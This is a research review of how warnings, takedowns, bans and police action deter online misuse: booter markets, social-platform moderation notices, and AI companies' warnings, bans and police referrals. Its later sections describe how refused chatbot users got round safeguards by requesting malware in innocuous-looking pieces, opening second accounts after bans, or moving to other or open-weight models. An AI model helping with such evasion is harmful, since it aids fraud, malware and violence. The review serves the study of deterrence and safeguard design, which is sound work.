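Buyers of online attacks are more clearly human than computer intruders and usually less skilled. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers include gamers who want to knock an opponent offline and teenagers who want to disrupt a school's online exam. Many wrongly believe buying an attack is legal. Like someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email, they rely on a service to do what they couldn't easily do themselves.

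Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared several ways police had tried to shrink this market. They used decoy servers to count attacks, imitating the servers that booters use to bounce traffic at their victims. They also collected the running attack totals that many booters publish as advertising.

Attacks rise and fall with school holidays, and the market was growing, so Collier and colleagues built a statistical model of the number to expect each week. They then estimated how far attacks fell below that number around each police action. The model gives each action a coefficient *β*, which corresponds to a percentage change of

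100 × (*e*^*β* − 1).

For the FBI's action in December 2018, *β* was −0.393, which means about 32% fewer attacks than expected. The table lists the five falls in attacks that were statistically significant worldwide.

| Event | Change in attacks | 95% interval | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | −33% to −25% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | −32% to −25% | 3 weeks |
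| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | −30% to −12% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the attack tool Mirai, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | −46% to −34% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | −37% to −27% | 10 weeks |

The published interval for vDOS doesn't contain its own estimate, so at least one of those figures must be slightly wrong.

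These links are less certain than the intervals imply. Collier and colleagues looked for periods with unusually few attacks and matched them to known events. There were about a dozen arrests, sentences and takedowns in less than three years, so some matches could be coincidences. Events also overlapped. In December 2016, police in several countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects, most of them young users of booters. At the time, attacks were still low after the forum closure, so the data can't show what the arrests added.

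Differences between countries make some of the links between enforcement and attack numbers more believable. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not clearly in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Enforcement can provoke people as well as deter them, though nobody has shown that the wording of a notice had any effect here.

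Criminal sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell sharply around the time of the Mirai case, but other disruption happened then too, and several other widely reported sentences had no clear effect. The most durable change came from closing the forum section where customers could find and compare booters, which made attacks harder to buy without punishing any of the section's users.

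Small obstacles can deter many customers. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS which found that, after PayPal stopped handling its payments, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor, but most apparently found even a new way to pay too much trouble.

### Search adverts from the police

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on the UK stopped growing during the campaign. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to about zero, while the slope for the United States rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

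Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly discouraged newcomers by correcting their belief that booters were legal. In the terms of situational prevention, the adverts removed an excuse. Collier and colleagues don't regard this as classical deterrence. If they are right, stating the law plainly could help most when a person doesn't know it.

The effect seems surprisingly large for such a small campaign. In January 2018, Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked on them 517 times. Police also visited some potential offenders at home during the same period. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, suggest that the visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may explain the British result.

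Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns in six European countries, using the same difference-in-differences design as the Google study and similar countries without adverts as the comparison. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign, and both changes were statistically significant. The other five estimates ranged from a 27% fall in Denmark to a 14% rise in Finland, and none was clearly different from zero.

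This fails to confirm the British result, but it doesn't prove that adverts are useless. For Finland, a simple calculation from the published margin of error gives a range from a 24% fall to a 72% rise. The researchers also chose the comparison countries separately for each campaign, dropping those whose earlier trends didn't match. This is a reasonable precaution, but different choices could have produced different estimates.

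Another problem is that the data show where the victims are, not where the buyers are. In leaked records from one booter, 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from buyers in the country. If that share is typical and adverts stopped a fifth of attacks by Dutch buyers, attacks on Dutch victims would fall by only about 10%. Attack numbers vary so much from week to week that the study could easily miss a change of that size.

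The first Dutch campaign also compared four wordings. Moneva and colleagues rotated the adverts among people who searched for terms such as "how to DDoS" (launch an attack from many computers at once) and counted how many clicked. The table covers adverts that appeared at the top of the search results.

| Approach | Headline, translated from Dutch | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Social | "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | 9.3% |
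| Deterrent | "A DDoS attack is illegal" | 7.6% |
| Informative | "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | 5.4% |

The social advert attracted more clicks than the legal warning, and the difference was statistically significant. But Google didn't rotate the adverts randomly, and it displayed the social advert more than twice as often as the reorienting one. Clicks also don't measure deterrence, since someone who read the legal warning and closed the browser would count as having ignored it.

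About 85% of the people who clicked left the linked page immediately, whether it came from the police or from a video game league. Moneva and Leukfeldt's later evaluation found no measurable effect of this campaign on attacks. The wording changed what people clicked on, as it did on the search engine Ahmia, but nobody has shown that it changed how many attacks they bought.

### Where customers went after the takedowns

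In December 2022, police in several countries began a much larger operation against booters. The FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and visitors saw a notice about the takedown and the law. A second wave in May 2023 seized 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the market using visits to the seized sites, four sets of attack data and messages between users.

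After the first wave of takedowns, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters from the second wave returned, typically within two days. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for at most about six weeks. The second had no clear effect. The estimate for the first wave may be too high, because attacks also fell significantly in two of the four datasets the previous Christmas, when there had been no takedown.

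The seized sites had received about 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements received about 5,000, although most had nearly the same name. The two largest surviving booters stayed roughly the same size, so the drop wasn't due to everyone switching to them. Smaller new booters seem to account for most of the recovery in attacks, and some users may have turned to other methods.

Vu and colleagues could also track visitors across the seized sites. About a quarter of the internet addresses recorded at one seized booter also appeared at another, and just under 1% appeared at more than ten. The people using the other three quarters may have given up or gone to a booter the police hadn't seized. As in WildChat, internet addresses are only a rough guide to individuals.

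Attacks didn't fall as much as the number of visitors. Perhaps the people who left had bought very little. In an invented example, 80 of a booter's customers buy one attack a month each, and the other 20 buy twenty each. If the 80 occasional buyers all leave, the booter loses 80% of its customers, but monthly attacks fall from 480 to 400, or 17%. Customers switching to booters that hadn't been seized could also produce a similar pattern. Still, after the second wave, visits to the returned booters recovered within two weeks, which Vu and colleagues take as a sign that a smaller and more committed group remained.

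The National Crime Agency also tried to make customers distrust the market by setting up fake booters. People who registered on them saw a warning, and officers visited a few at home. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, and traffic peaked on 30 December. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog summary of the research, explains that customers would start to wonder whether the police ran the next booter too.

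People on the large hacking site HackForums seemed to become more worried about arrest. Five years earlier, they had mostly talked about how little the British police could do. The greater fear didn't stop attacks from recovering, perhaps partly because the forum's members were no longer major customers of booters.

### Casual and committed offenders

Commitment seems to matter more than fear alone. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly remove people who are only weakly involved. Half the booters from the first wave closed for good, and one operator called the business "risky and unsustainable" the day after the seizures. The operators who stayed got faster at setting up new web addresses.

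The booter market, though, provides better evidence about commitment than about skill, because most of its customers appear to have been unskilled. Only about 2% of sessions on the seized sites began through a known public service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor. Yet some of these unskilled customers kept looking for a working booter. Testa and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that skill weakens a warning, although it used administrative access as a rough substitute for skill.

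Moneva and colleagues expect warnings to work best on beginners, because experienced criminals already know the law and may earn a lot from breaking it. This is plausible and fits what happened in Britain, where the number of attacks stopped growing while existing customers apparently carried on. But the studies of adverts couldn't identify individual buyers, so they didn't test the prediction directly.

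When people do respond, many change how they offend instead of giving up. Intruders spent less time on decoy computers. Collier and colleagues found that after the 2018 takedowns, the number of attacks of the type their decoys could detect stopped growing, while the totals published by booters kept rising. They believe the market had moved to a method the decoys couldn't detect. An AI company could similarly mistake a change of method for a drop in misuse if it counted only the harmful requests its filters detect.

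The gap between customers and attacks also matters when a company judges a new refusal. If a warning drives away many curious users who would each try only once more, the number of people who retry will fall sharply, but a few persistent users may still send most of the harmful requests. Counting both people and requests would show this. For the persistent users, evidence from the booter market supports making the service itself harder to misuse, since closing a marketplace had a longer effect than any single court sentence or arrest that Collier and colleagues could identify.

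## Notices to rule-breakers on social platforms

Social media users often have followers and years of posts to lose, whereas a customer of a closed booter can move to another one and lose very little. Social media accounts also let researchers track users for weeks after a warning. Most of these studies concern insults and hate speech, so, like the Alexa experiment, they may be a poor guide to how someone planning a fraud would respond.

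### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week test of a prompt on Twitter (now X), which began in February 2021, when all three researchers worked for the company. If software rated a reply as likely to be offensive when someone was about to send it, Twitter displayed the text again and asked whether the writer wanted to review it. The writer could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The researchers randomly assigned 219,052 people who wrote at least one such reply to see the prompt or not.

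People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and chose to edit 22%. The 22% overstates the improvement, because only 37 in a sample of 100 edited replies became less offensive. Another 23 barely changed, 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks, and 3 became more offensive. About one prompt in six therefore led to a cancelled or milder reply.

Over the six weeks, people in the prompt group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.80 per person, against 6.20). Both groups sent about the same number of replies in total, so the prompt didn't simply make people reply less.

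The prompt also seems to have influenced what people wrote later. In the control group, 37.9% of people wrote a second reply that qualified for the prompt, compared with 36.3% of those who had seen it. For five or more such replies, the shares were 8.6% and 7.5%. Katsaros and colleagues describe this second difference as a 20% fall in their discussion, but their counts give about 13%. Some of the fall may also be due to evasion, because the same software triggered the prompt and measured later behaviour. Someone who learned to disguise offensive words with asterisks could appear to have stopped using them.

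People cancelled about 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Those who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled their first prompted reply as often as those who triggered only one, so the effect wore off as frequent offenders saw more prompts. This may be partly because ignoring a prompt had no consequences.

### Warnings of suspension

In the summer of 2020, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested an explicit threat (*Short of Suspension*). They tracked 5,754 new Twitter accounts that had used hateful words, waited for Twitter to suspend some, and then picked 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users. At least 3% of each follower's recent tweets contained terms from a list of hateful words.

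The researchers randomly assigned each follower to a control group or to one of six warnings, which they sent as public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers. The warnings pointed out that Twitter had suspended someone the person followed and that hateful language could get them suspended too. There were three pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker version:

- the cost of losing an account;
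- the credibility of the threat;
- the legitimacy of the warning, which the stronger version tried to establish through respect, beginning "I understand that you have every right to express yourself".

In the following week, the average share of hateful tweets among people who got any warning fell by 0.7 percentage points from about 7% (a tenth). The average person in the study tweeted about 58 times a week, so one warning prevented less than half a hateful tweet per person that week.

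*Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the respectful warning reduced hateful language the most, by 15% to 20%. Neither warning about what users could lose had an effect clearly different from zero. But each group had only about 600 people, and none of the stronger versions did significantly better than its weaker counterpart, so the experiment doesn't establish which wording works best. It does show that a warning can reduce hateful language for a week, though the effect had disappeared a month later.

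Yildirim and colleagues found no evidence that anonymous users responded less or that people with many followers responded more, although they had expected both.

The senders had no power to suspend anyone. An official warning from Twitter might have been more credible, but Yildirim and colleagues caution that it could also have provoked a backlash, which their own warnings did not. Other users could also see these warnings, so some people may have responded out of embarrassment, whereas a chatbot's refusal is not shown to other users.

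### Explanations on Reddit

When Reddit moderators remove a post, they can explain why or say nothing. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that people who got an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

This doesn't prove that explanations change behaviour, because nobody assigned them at random. A moderator may explain the rules to a newcomer who seems sincere and silently remove a troll's post. Suppose half of the people whose posts are removed are sincere and half are trolls, and that 20% of the sincere people and 60% of the trolls break the rules again whether or not they get an explanation. If moderators explain removals to 80% of the sincere people but only 20% of the trolls, 28% of those who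 get an explanation will reoffend, compared with 52% of those who don't.

*Balancing Acts*, a newer study with a similar limitation, examines whether removing posts teaches people the rules or provokes a backlash. According to a summary by the UF Warrington College of Business, its data cover about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Removal was associated with fewer later violations and better-liked posts, especially when users got an explanation.

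The largest study of wording, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), covers 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Zhou and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to withdraw (post far less than before), resist (have an unusually high share of later posts removed) or comply (do neither). The average probability of compliance was 88% after formatting mistakes and 77% after harmful or illegal content. People who had posted harmful or illegal content were more likely both to withdraw and to resist.

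Longer messages were associated with more resistance, nearly five times as strongly for harmful content as for problems such as a new or unverified account. Very friendly, enthusiastic wording was associated with less resistance, particularly after harmful content. But few features of the wording were reliably linked to better outcomes for these users. Zhou and colleagues conclude that harmful violations are "stoppable but not easily changeable" through language. However, someone who "stopped" in their data may have opened a new account or moved to another site.

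These results are a weak basis for advice about wording. Moderators may write longer messages to people they expect to argue, which would make length look harmful even if it isn't. Only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, while about half concerned account problems such as too little "karma", Reddit's reputation score. A user with too little karma hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, and their next post may get through just because their score has risen.

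### Automatic removal on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied comment removal without randomly leaving threats of violence online. Facebook's software scores each comment on how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from people using the default view and doesn't tell the author. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

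Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so comparing their authors is close to a randomised experiment. Some comments above the threshold escape deletion and some below it don't, for example because another user reports them. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = change in later behaviour at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold.

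If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented an average of 0.12 violations.

The study covered 412 million comments by American adults between June and August 2022. The table shows the results for people with no recent violations, who got only a warning when Facebook deleted their comment. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

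| Time since the comment | Change in violations per person | Change in comments and posts per person |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| 14 days | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) |
| 21 days | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) | −4.0 (−9.4 to +1.5) |
| 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |

Deletion roughly halved the number of violations in the first week, from an average of 0.23 per person among people just below the threshold. This was partly because people wrote roughly a third less, but violations per comment also fell by about a quarter.

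Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting. But the figures are running totals, and about 60% of the 28-day reduction had occurred by the end of the first week. People didn't commit extra violations later to make up for the ones they had skipped, but the deletion probably prevented fewer new violations as time passed. The later estimates are too imprecise to show how quickly the effect faded.

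People who had broken the rules once before got a one-day suspension as well as the warning. Deletion reduced their violations by 0.11 in the week after the suspension and by 0.28 over 28 days. The one-week reduction is almost the same as for people who got only a warning, which weakly suggests that the suspension added little, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author's later behaviour, perhaps because authors didn't know Facebook had acted. Facebook also hid milder comments than it deleted, so the difference in effect between hiding and deleting may not be due to the warning alone.

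*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) also emphasises the lack of notice. It reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The stronger filter removed 95% of the offensive posts that people would have seen, but the amount of offensive content those people wrote did not fall. This trial randomised who saw offensive posts, not whether the people who wrote them were told about the filtering, so it can't show that a notice would have worked. People also wrote offensive content so rarely that the trial could have missed a sizeable fall.

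Facebook's software applies the same thresholds to everyone, which makes it a good example of consistent enforcement. The study doesn't directly measure the effect of consistency, however, because it compares deleting a comment with leaving it up or hiding it. Measuring that effect would require comparing, for example, a platform that always deletes such comments with one that deletes them half the time.

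### Fairness or fear

Deterrence theory attributes these results to fear of consequences. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues offer a different explanation, called procedural justice. In this theory, people obey rules mainly because they think the authority behind them is fair, and they judge its fairness by whether it explains its decisions, treats everyone alike and shows respect.

In *Social media governance*, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to people whose posts Facebook had removed. They concluded that a process users regard as fair can reduce repeat violations. Katsaros and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people who were taught about the rules in the week after a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* extends the approach to Twitter with a survey of 10,487 rule-breakers.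 Surveys can't easily show that fairness causes compliance, because people who broke a rule by accident may be more willing both to call the process fair and to follow the rule next time.

Many of the results fit both theories. Consistent enforcement makes punishment more certain, but it also makes the rules seem fairer. An explanation after a removal shows respect, but it also proves that someone noticed. To tell the theories apart, researchers need cases in which they make different predictions:

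| Finding | Deterrence | Procedural justice |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt worked without a penalty | Unexpected, unless people inferred one | Compatible, though the prompt mainly gave people time to think |
| The respectful suspension warning did best and the cost warnings did worst | Unexpected | Expected, but the differences may be due to chance |
| Anonymous users and those with few followers responded about as much as others | Unexpected | Compatible |
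| The effect of a suspension warning disappeared within a month | Expected if no punishment follows | Less expected, since respect for a rule should last longer |
| Education about the rules reduced later removals on Facebook | Compatible, if it reminded people that Facebook was watching | Expected |

The table slightly favours procedural justice, but a third explanation fits at least as well. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that their warnings may simply have made people think about their language. That would explain why the different wordings had similar effects, why stressing the consequences didn't help and why the effect faded. It would also explain the effect of Twitter's prompt, which interrupted people in a heated moment. If so, notices should be much less likely to stop someone who has already thought carefully about what they want.

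The theories may also depend on each other. Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, review field experiments on Reddit, Nextdoor and Facebook in which reminders of the rules reduced harmful behaviour. On Reddit's science forum, a reminder at the top of discussions also made newcomers more willing to post. But Grüning and Kamin repeat a warning from earlier research that reminders may work only if they state the consequences of breaking the rules as clearly as the rules themselves.

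A better test would randomly assign rule-breakers to receive a plain notice, one with an explanation, one with a threat, or one with both. If the explanation reduced repeat violations without the threat, it would be hard to attribute the whole effect to fear. None of these experiments used this design to separate the effects of explanations and threats.

### Meta's move to explanations

Facebook used to impose long penalties quickly, such as a 30-day ban on posting. In February 2023, its owner, Meta, announced in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) that it would focus on explaining removals and would typically start restricting accounts at the seventh violation. It would still act immediately on serious violations, including terrorism and child exploitation.

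Bickert, then Meta's head of content policy, said the long bans had frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and had taught them little about the rules. The bans had also made patterns of violations harder to spot, which sometimes let determined offenders stay on the site longer. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had pressed for the change and welcomed it.

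Meta's main published figure is that nearly 80% of users with few strikes (recorded violations) don't break the rules again within 60 days. Bickert takes this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, but the figure, like Pornhub's 82%, has no comparison group. In the control group of Twitter's six-week experiment, 62% of people who wrote one offensive reply didn't write another that qualified for the prompt, although nobody had warned them. The offences and periods differ, but many people evidently stop without any notice. Meta (2023) says the change was based partly on "global testing", but neither announcement gives the results.

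Practitioners quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) defend a similar approach, saying that most rule-breakers don't reoffend and that those who continue after a chance to change have shown their intentions. They favour harsher penalties for those who continue, such as banning the person's device as well as the account. Their view is based on professional experience rather than a test of the policy, but it fits the evidence that a few persistent users cause much of the harm.

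### What a chatbot user has to lose

Notices on social platforms probably work best when people have an account they want to keep, can see that violations count against them and expect a penalty if they continue. No trial varied these three conditions separately. This view rests partly on deterrence research and partly on the finding that prompts and warnings lost their effect when no consequences followed.

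Chatbot users differ from social media users most in how much they value their accounts, and a visitor who hasn't logged in has almost nothing to lose. Even a valued chatbot account usually has no followers, so an owner who loses it doesn't lose an audience or public reputation. However, Yildirim and colleagues found that people with few followers responded to the warnings about as much as people with many, which is a reason not to put too much weight on this difference.

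A company can more easily show users a record of their violations. Most refusals probably don't tell users whether a request has counted against their account, but a message such as "This is your second violation, and a third will limit your account" would. Users would also have a reason to object when the model misclassified a harmless request, so the company would need a way to correct the record.

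AI companies ban accounts. A company that showed users a strike count would have to enforce the limit, or the warning would soon lose its effect.

Meta's seven-strike schedule would be a poor model for handling dangerous requests to a chatbot. A lenient schedule does limited damage on Facebook, which can delete each of the first six posts, but a chatbot can't take back an answer it has given. If a misuser has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts without a penalty give them a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, and a calculating person could stop before the seventh to avoid the penalty. A gentler schedule makes more sense for someone who keeps requesting a violent story, because an extra success does little harm and the model is more likely to have misjudged the request.

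## When AI companies warn, ban or report users, and where those users go

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor chats, warn users and ban accounts, but they explain this mostly in help pages, policies and emails. Refusals seem to mention it rarely, so someone who reads only the chat could be refused many times without learning that the attempts may count against them.

### What the companies tell users

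OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the fullest description. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff then review the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer investigation or decide that the user should be banned. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones.

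OpenAI warns some users before restricting or banning their accounts. *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists harmful prompts and attempts to get around the safety filters among the reasons for a warning, so a retry can count against a user even if the model refuses again. Further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent loss of the account. Users can appeal through a link in the email that accompanies the warning. OpenAI takes past violations into account but, unlike Meta, doesn't specify how many violations trigger penalties.

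Anthropic also warns people when it believes their prompts break its rules, and it lists repeated violations among its reasons for bans. When a business builds Claude into its own products, the warnings depend on how much prohibited activity occurs across the business's account. These warnings go to the business, so a person misusing the product may never see them.

An emailed warning has some advantages over a sentence in a refusal. It is rarer, and it shows that the company has connected the request to a particular account. The Austrian letters similarly showed evaders that the agency had noticed their household. But the email may arrive after the person has finished, and someone who signed up with a throwaway address may never read it.

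Anthropic also has a penalty that works without any message. *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply stricter filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, then remove them after a period with few or no violations. In the decision rule, this lowers *p*, the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The misuser from the earlier examples stops once *p* falls below 7%, so a filter that cut it from 10% to 5% would be enough. They would need some failed attempts to notice the change, though. Telling people about the filter would also give them a reason to follow the rules, because doing so gets it removed.

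### When the police get involved

OpenAI contacts the police when a conversation suggests "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its staff can find such a risk even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

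Governments can also ask for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations or files in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. These requests may not concern misuse of ChatGPT. The numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a fraudster who knew them would have little reason to fear the police because ChatGPT refused one prompt.

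Child sexual abuse material is an exception. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Anthropic sent 15,079, about 84% of them after software matched an uploaded file to a known image. A company that warned users it reports this material would be describing something it does every day, while the same warning about phishing emails would be much closer to a bluff.

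A report is also more threatening if the company knows who the user is. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has been able to ask people with consumer accounts to verify their identity, which may involve a government document and biometric data. Business customers are exempt, and Techzine notes that Anthropic hasn't explained when it will ask for verification. If identity checks tripled the share of traceable accounts in the earlier estimate, the chance of punishment would rise from 0.9% to 2.7%, enough to stop the misuser in the example. The checks would deter people only if they knew about them and believed the company would use the information.

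### Millions of bans and no count of warnings

Anthropic has published the number of accounts it banned in each half-year since the second half of 2024. The table combines its figures from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns were calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals |
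|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. The totals include bans for signing up from countries it doesn't serve and for other breaches of its terms, and they aren't broken down by reason, so they don't show whether misuse rose. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only cases with enough detail to study, so the analysis can't show what share of all bans involved hacking.

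Users usually appeal fewer than one ban in twenty. Some of those who don't appeal presumably know they broke the rules. Others may not have valued the account, or may have given up on Claude or opened a new account. If many of the accounts were disposable, one would expect few appeals, and the bans would have little effect on the accounts' owners. The low appeal rate also makes it hard to estimate how many bans were mistaken, because people who believe they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal.

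The figures don't include warnings, so they can't show how many people stop after receiving one. OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide totals for warnings, bans or appeals. The company does publish enforcement data for the European Union, but it counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Those data therefore don't separate people who lost access from people who only received a warning.

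Even a count of warnings would have limited use without a comparison group. Both companies could randomly delay some warnings in low-risk cases and compare how often warned and unwarned users broke the rules again.

### A second account after a ban

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. CP24 (2026) reports that after the killings, the company told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that she had opened a second account despite its systems for keeping banned users out. OpenAI found that account only after the police released her name.

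OpenAI's software had detected the first account. Staff reviewed and banned it but didn't tell the police, because in the company's view they had found no "credible and imminent planning". According to the letter, OpenAI had since changed its rules and would now refer the same account to the police. The company also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reports.

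*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics influenced such decisions.

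The case shows that a ban can fail to keep a determined person off a service, but it is weak evidence about warnings. Neither CP24 nor Bond describes the notice she received or what she discussed through the second account. She may have continued to ask about violence, which would count as persistence here, or she may have used ChatGPT for something else. One case also cannot show how often banned users return, because those who stayed away would not have made the news.

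One weakness of bans as a response to danger is that the banned person can open another account. OpenAI lost sight of someone it had already identified as worrying because it didn't connect the person's two accounts. A police referral concerns the person rather than the account, so it still applies if they move to another company's chatbot. But referrals also put more innocent people at risk of a police visit, and the public's reaction to the prospect of such reporting is another drawback.

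### The time it takes to come back

Whether a banned user returns depends partly on how much trouble it is to return. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way for companies to measure that difficulty. In their example, a company temporarily suspends users who make repeated suspicious requests, then warns and bans those who continue, and its staff report the worst cases to the authorities.

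The company hires testers to try to get harmful answers and records how long they take. A real ban would interrupt the test, so the company tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and this sets the size of the penalty.

The company then estimates how much time people without expertise would be willing to spend on causing serious harm. Let *w*(*t*) be the share of them who would spend *t* hours, and *s*(*t*) the chance that someone succeeds in that time. In a simplified version of the method, the risk from each potential misuser is the sum, over all values of *t*, of

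*w*(*t*) × *s*(*t*).

Refusals and bans take up some of the person's time, which lowers *s*(*t*). Their wording matters only if it changes *w*(*t*), for example by persuading the person that the effort isn't worth it.

A small example shows why the cost of a new account is so important. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and takes three minutes, and the company bans an account after five failures. On average the person needs ten attempts, or 30 minutes. The chance of failing five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the average number of bans before the first success is

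0.59 + 0.59² + 0.59³ + … = 1.44.

The bans add only about 14 minutes if a new account takes ten minutes to set up, but more than 14 hours if an identity check raises the setup time to ten hours. Many people would give up before spending that long. A sentence threatening a ban should deter people roughly as much as the ban itself, at least if they have been banned before.

Clymer and colleagues designed the method for attempts at large-scale harm by people with less than $30,000, not for everyday fraud. The company in their paper is hypothetical, and the method requires experts to guess how much time dangerous people would spend. But the method is useful because it compares the risk with the assistant to the risk if the company had never released it, and its final figure is the difference. If people can already get the same help from an unguarded tool, the risk is high even without the assistant,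 and warnings on one more chatbot can't reduce it much.

### Refused users in the threat reports

AI companies have reported several cases of people who continued their misuse elsewhere. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and it increasingly found them using more than one company's models. One influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI treats this as a striking example of switching between models. The group may have moved to Claude because it lost access to ChatGPT, or it may have used both from the start.

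Other users stayed with ChatGPT but changed what they asked for. When it refused to write plainly malicious code for a group of Russian-speaking malware developers, they asked instead for pieces of software that also have innocent uses. They used several accounts, all of which OpenAI later closed. People using a set of Chinese-language accounts to write phishing emails with ChatGPT also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they did.

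The most detailed case is that of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI reports that the user stopped writing after the refusal in mid-October 2025 and came back at the end of the month with a progress report to polish. The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and no company can see what someone does with a downloaded copy or ban them from using it.

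A study of chat logs might have counted this refusal as a success, because the user stopped for about two weeks. But the user then returned and gave the same company a report on a secret operation, which suggests that the refusal hadn't made them afraid of monitoring. A clear statement about monitoring might have kept them away, but OpenAI would then have lost its best evidence about the campaign and the wider network behind it.

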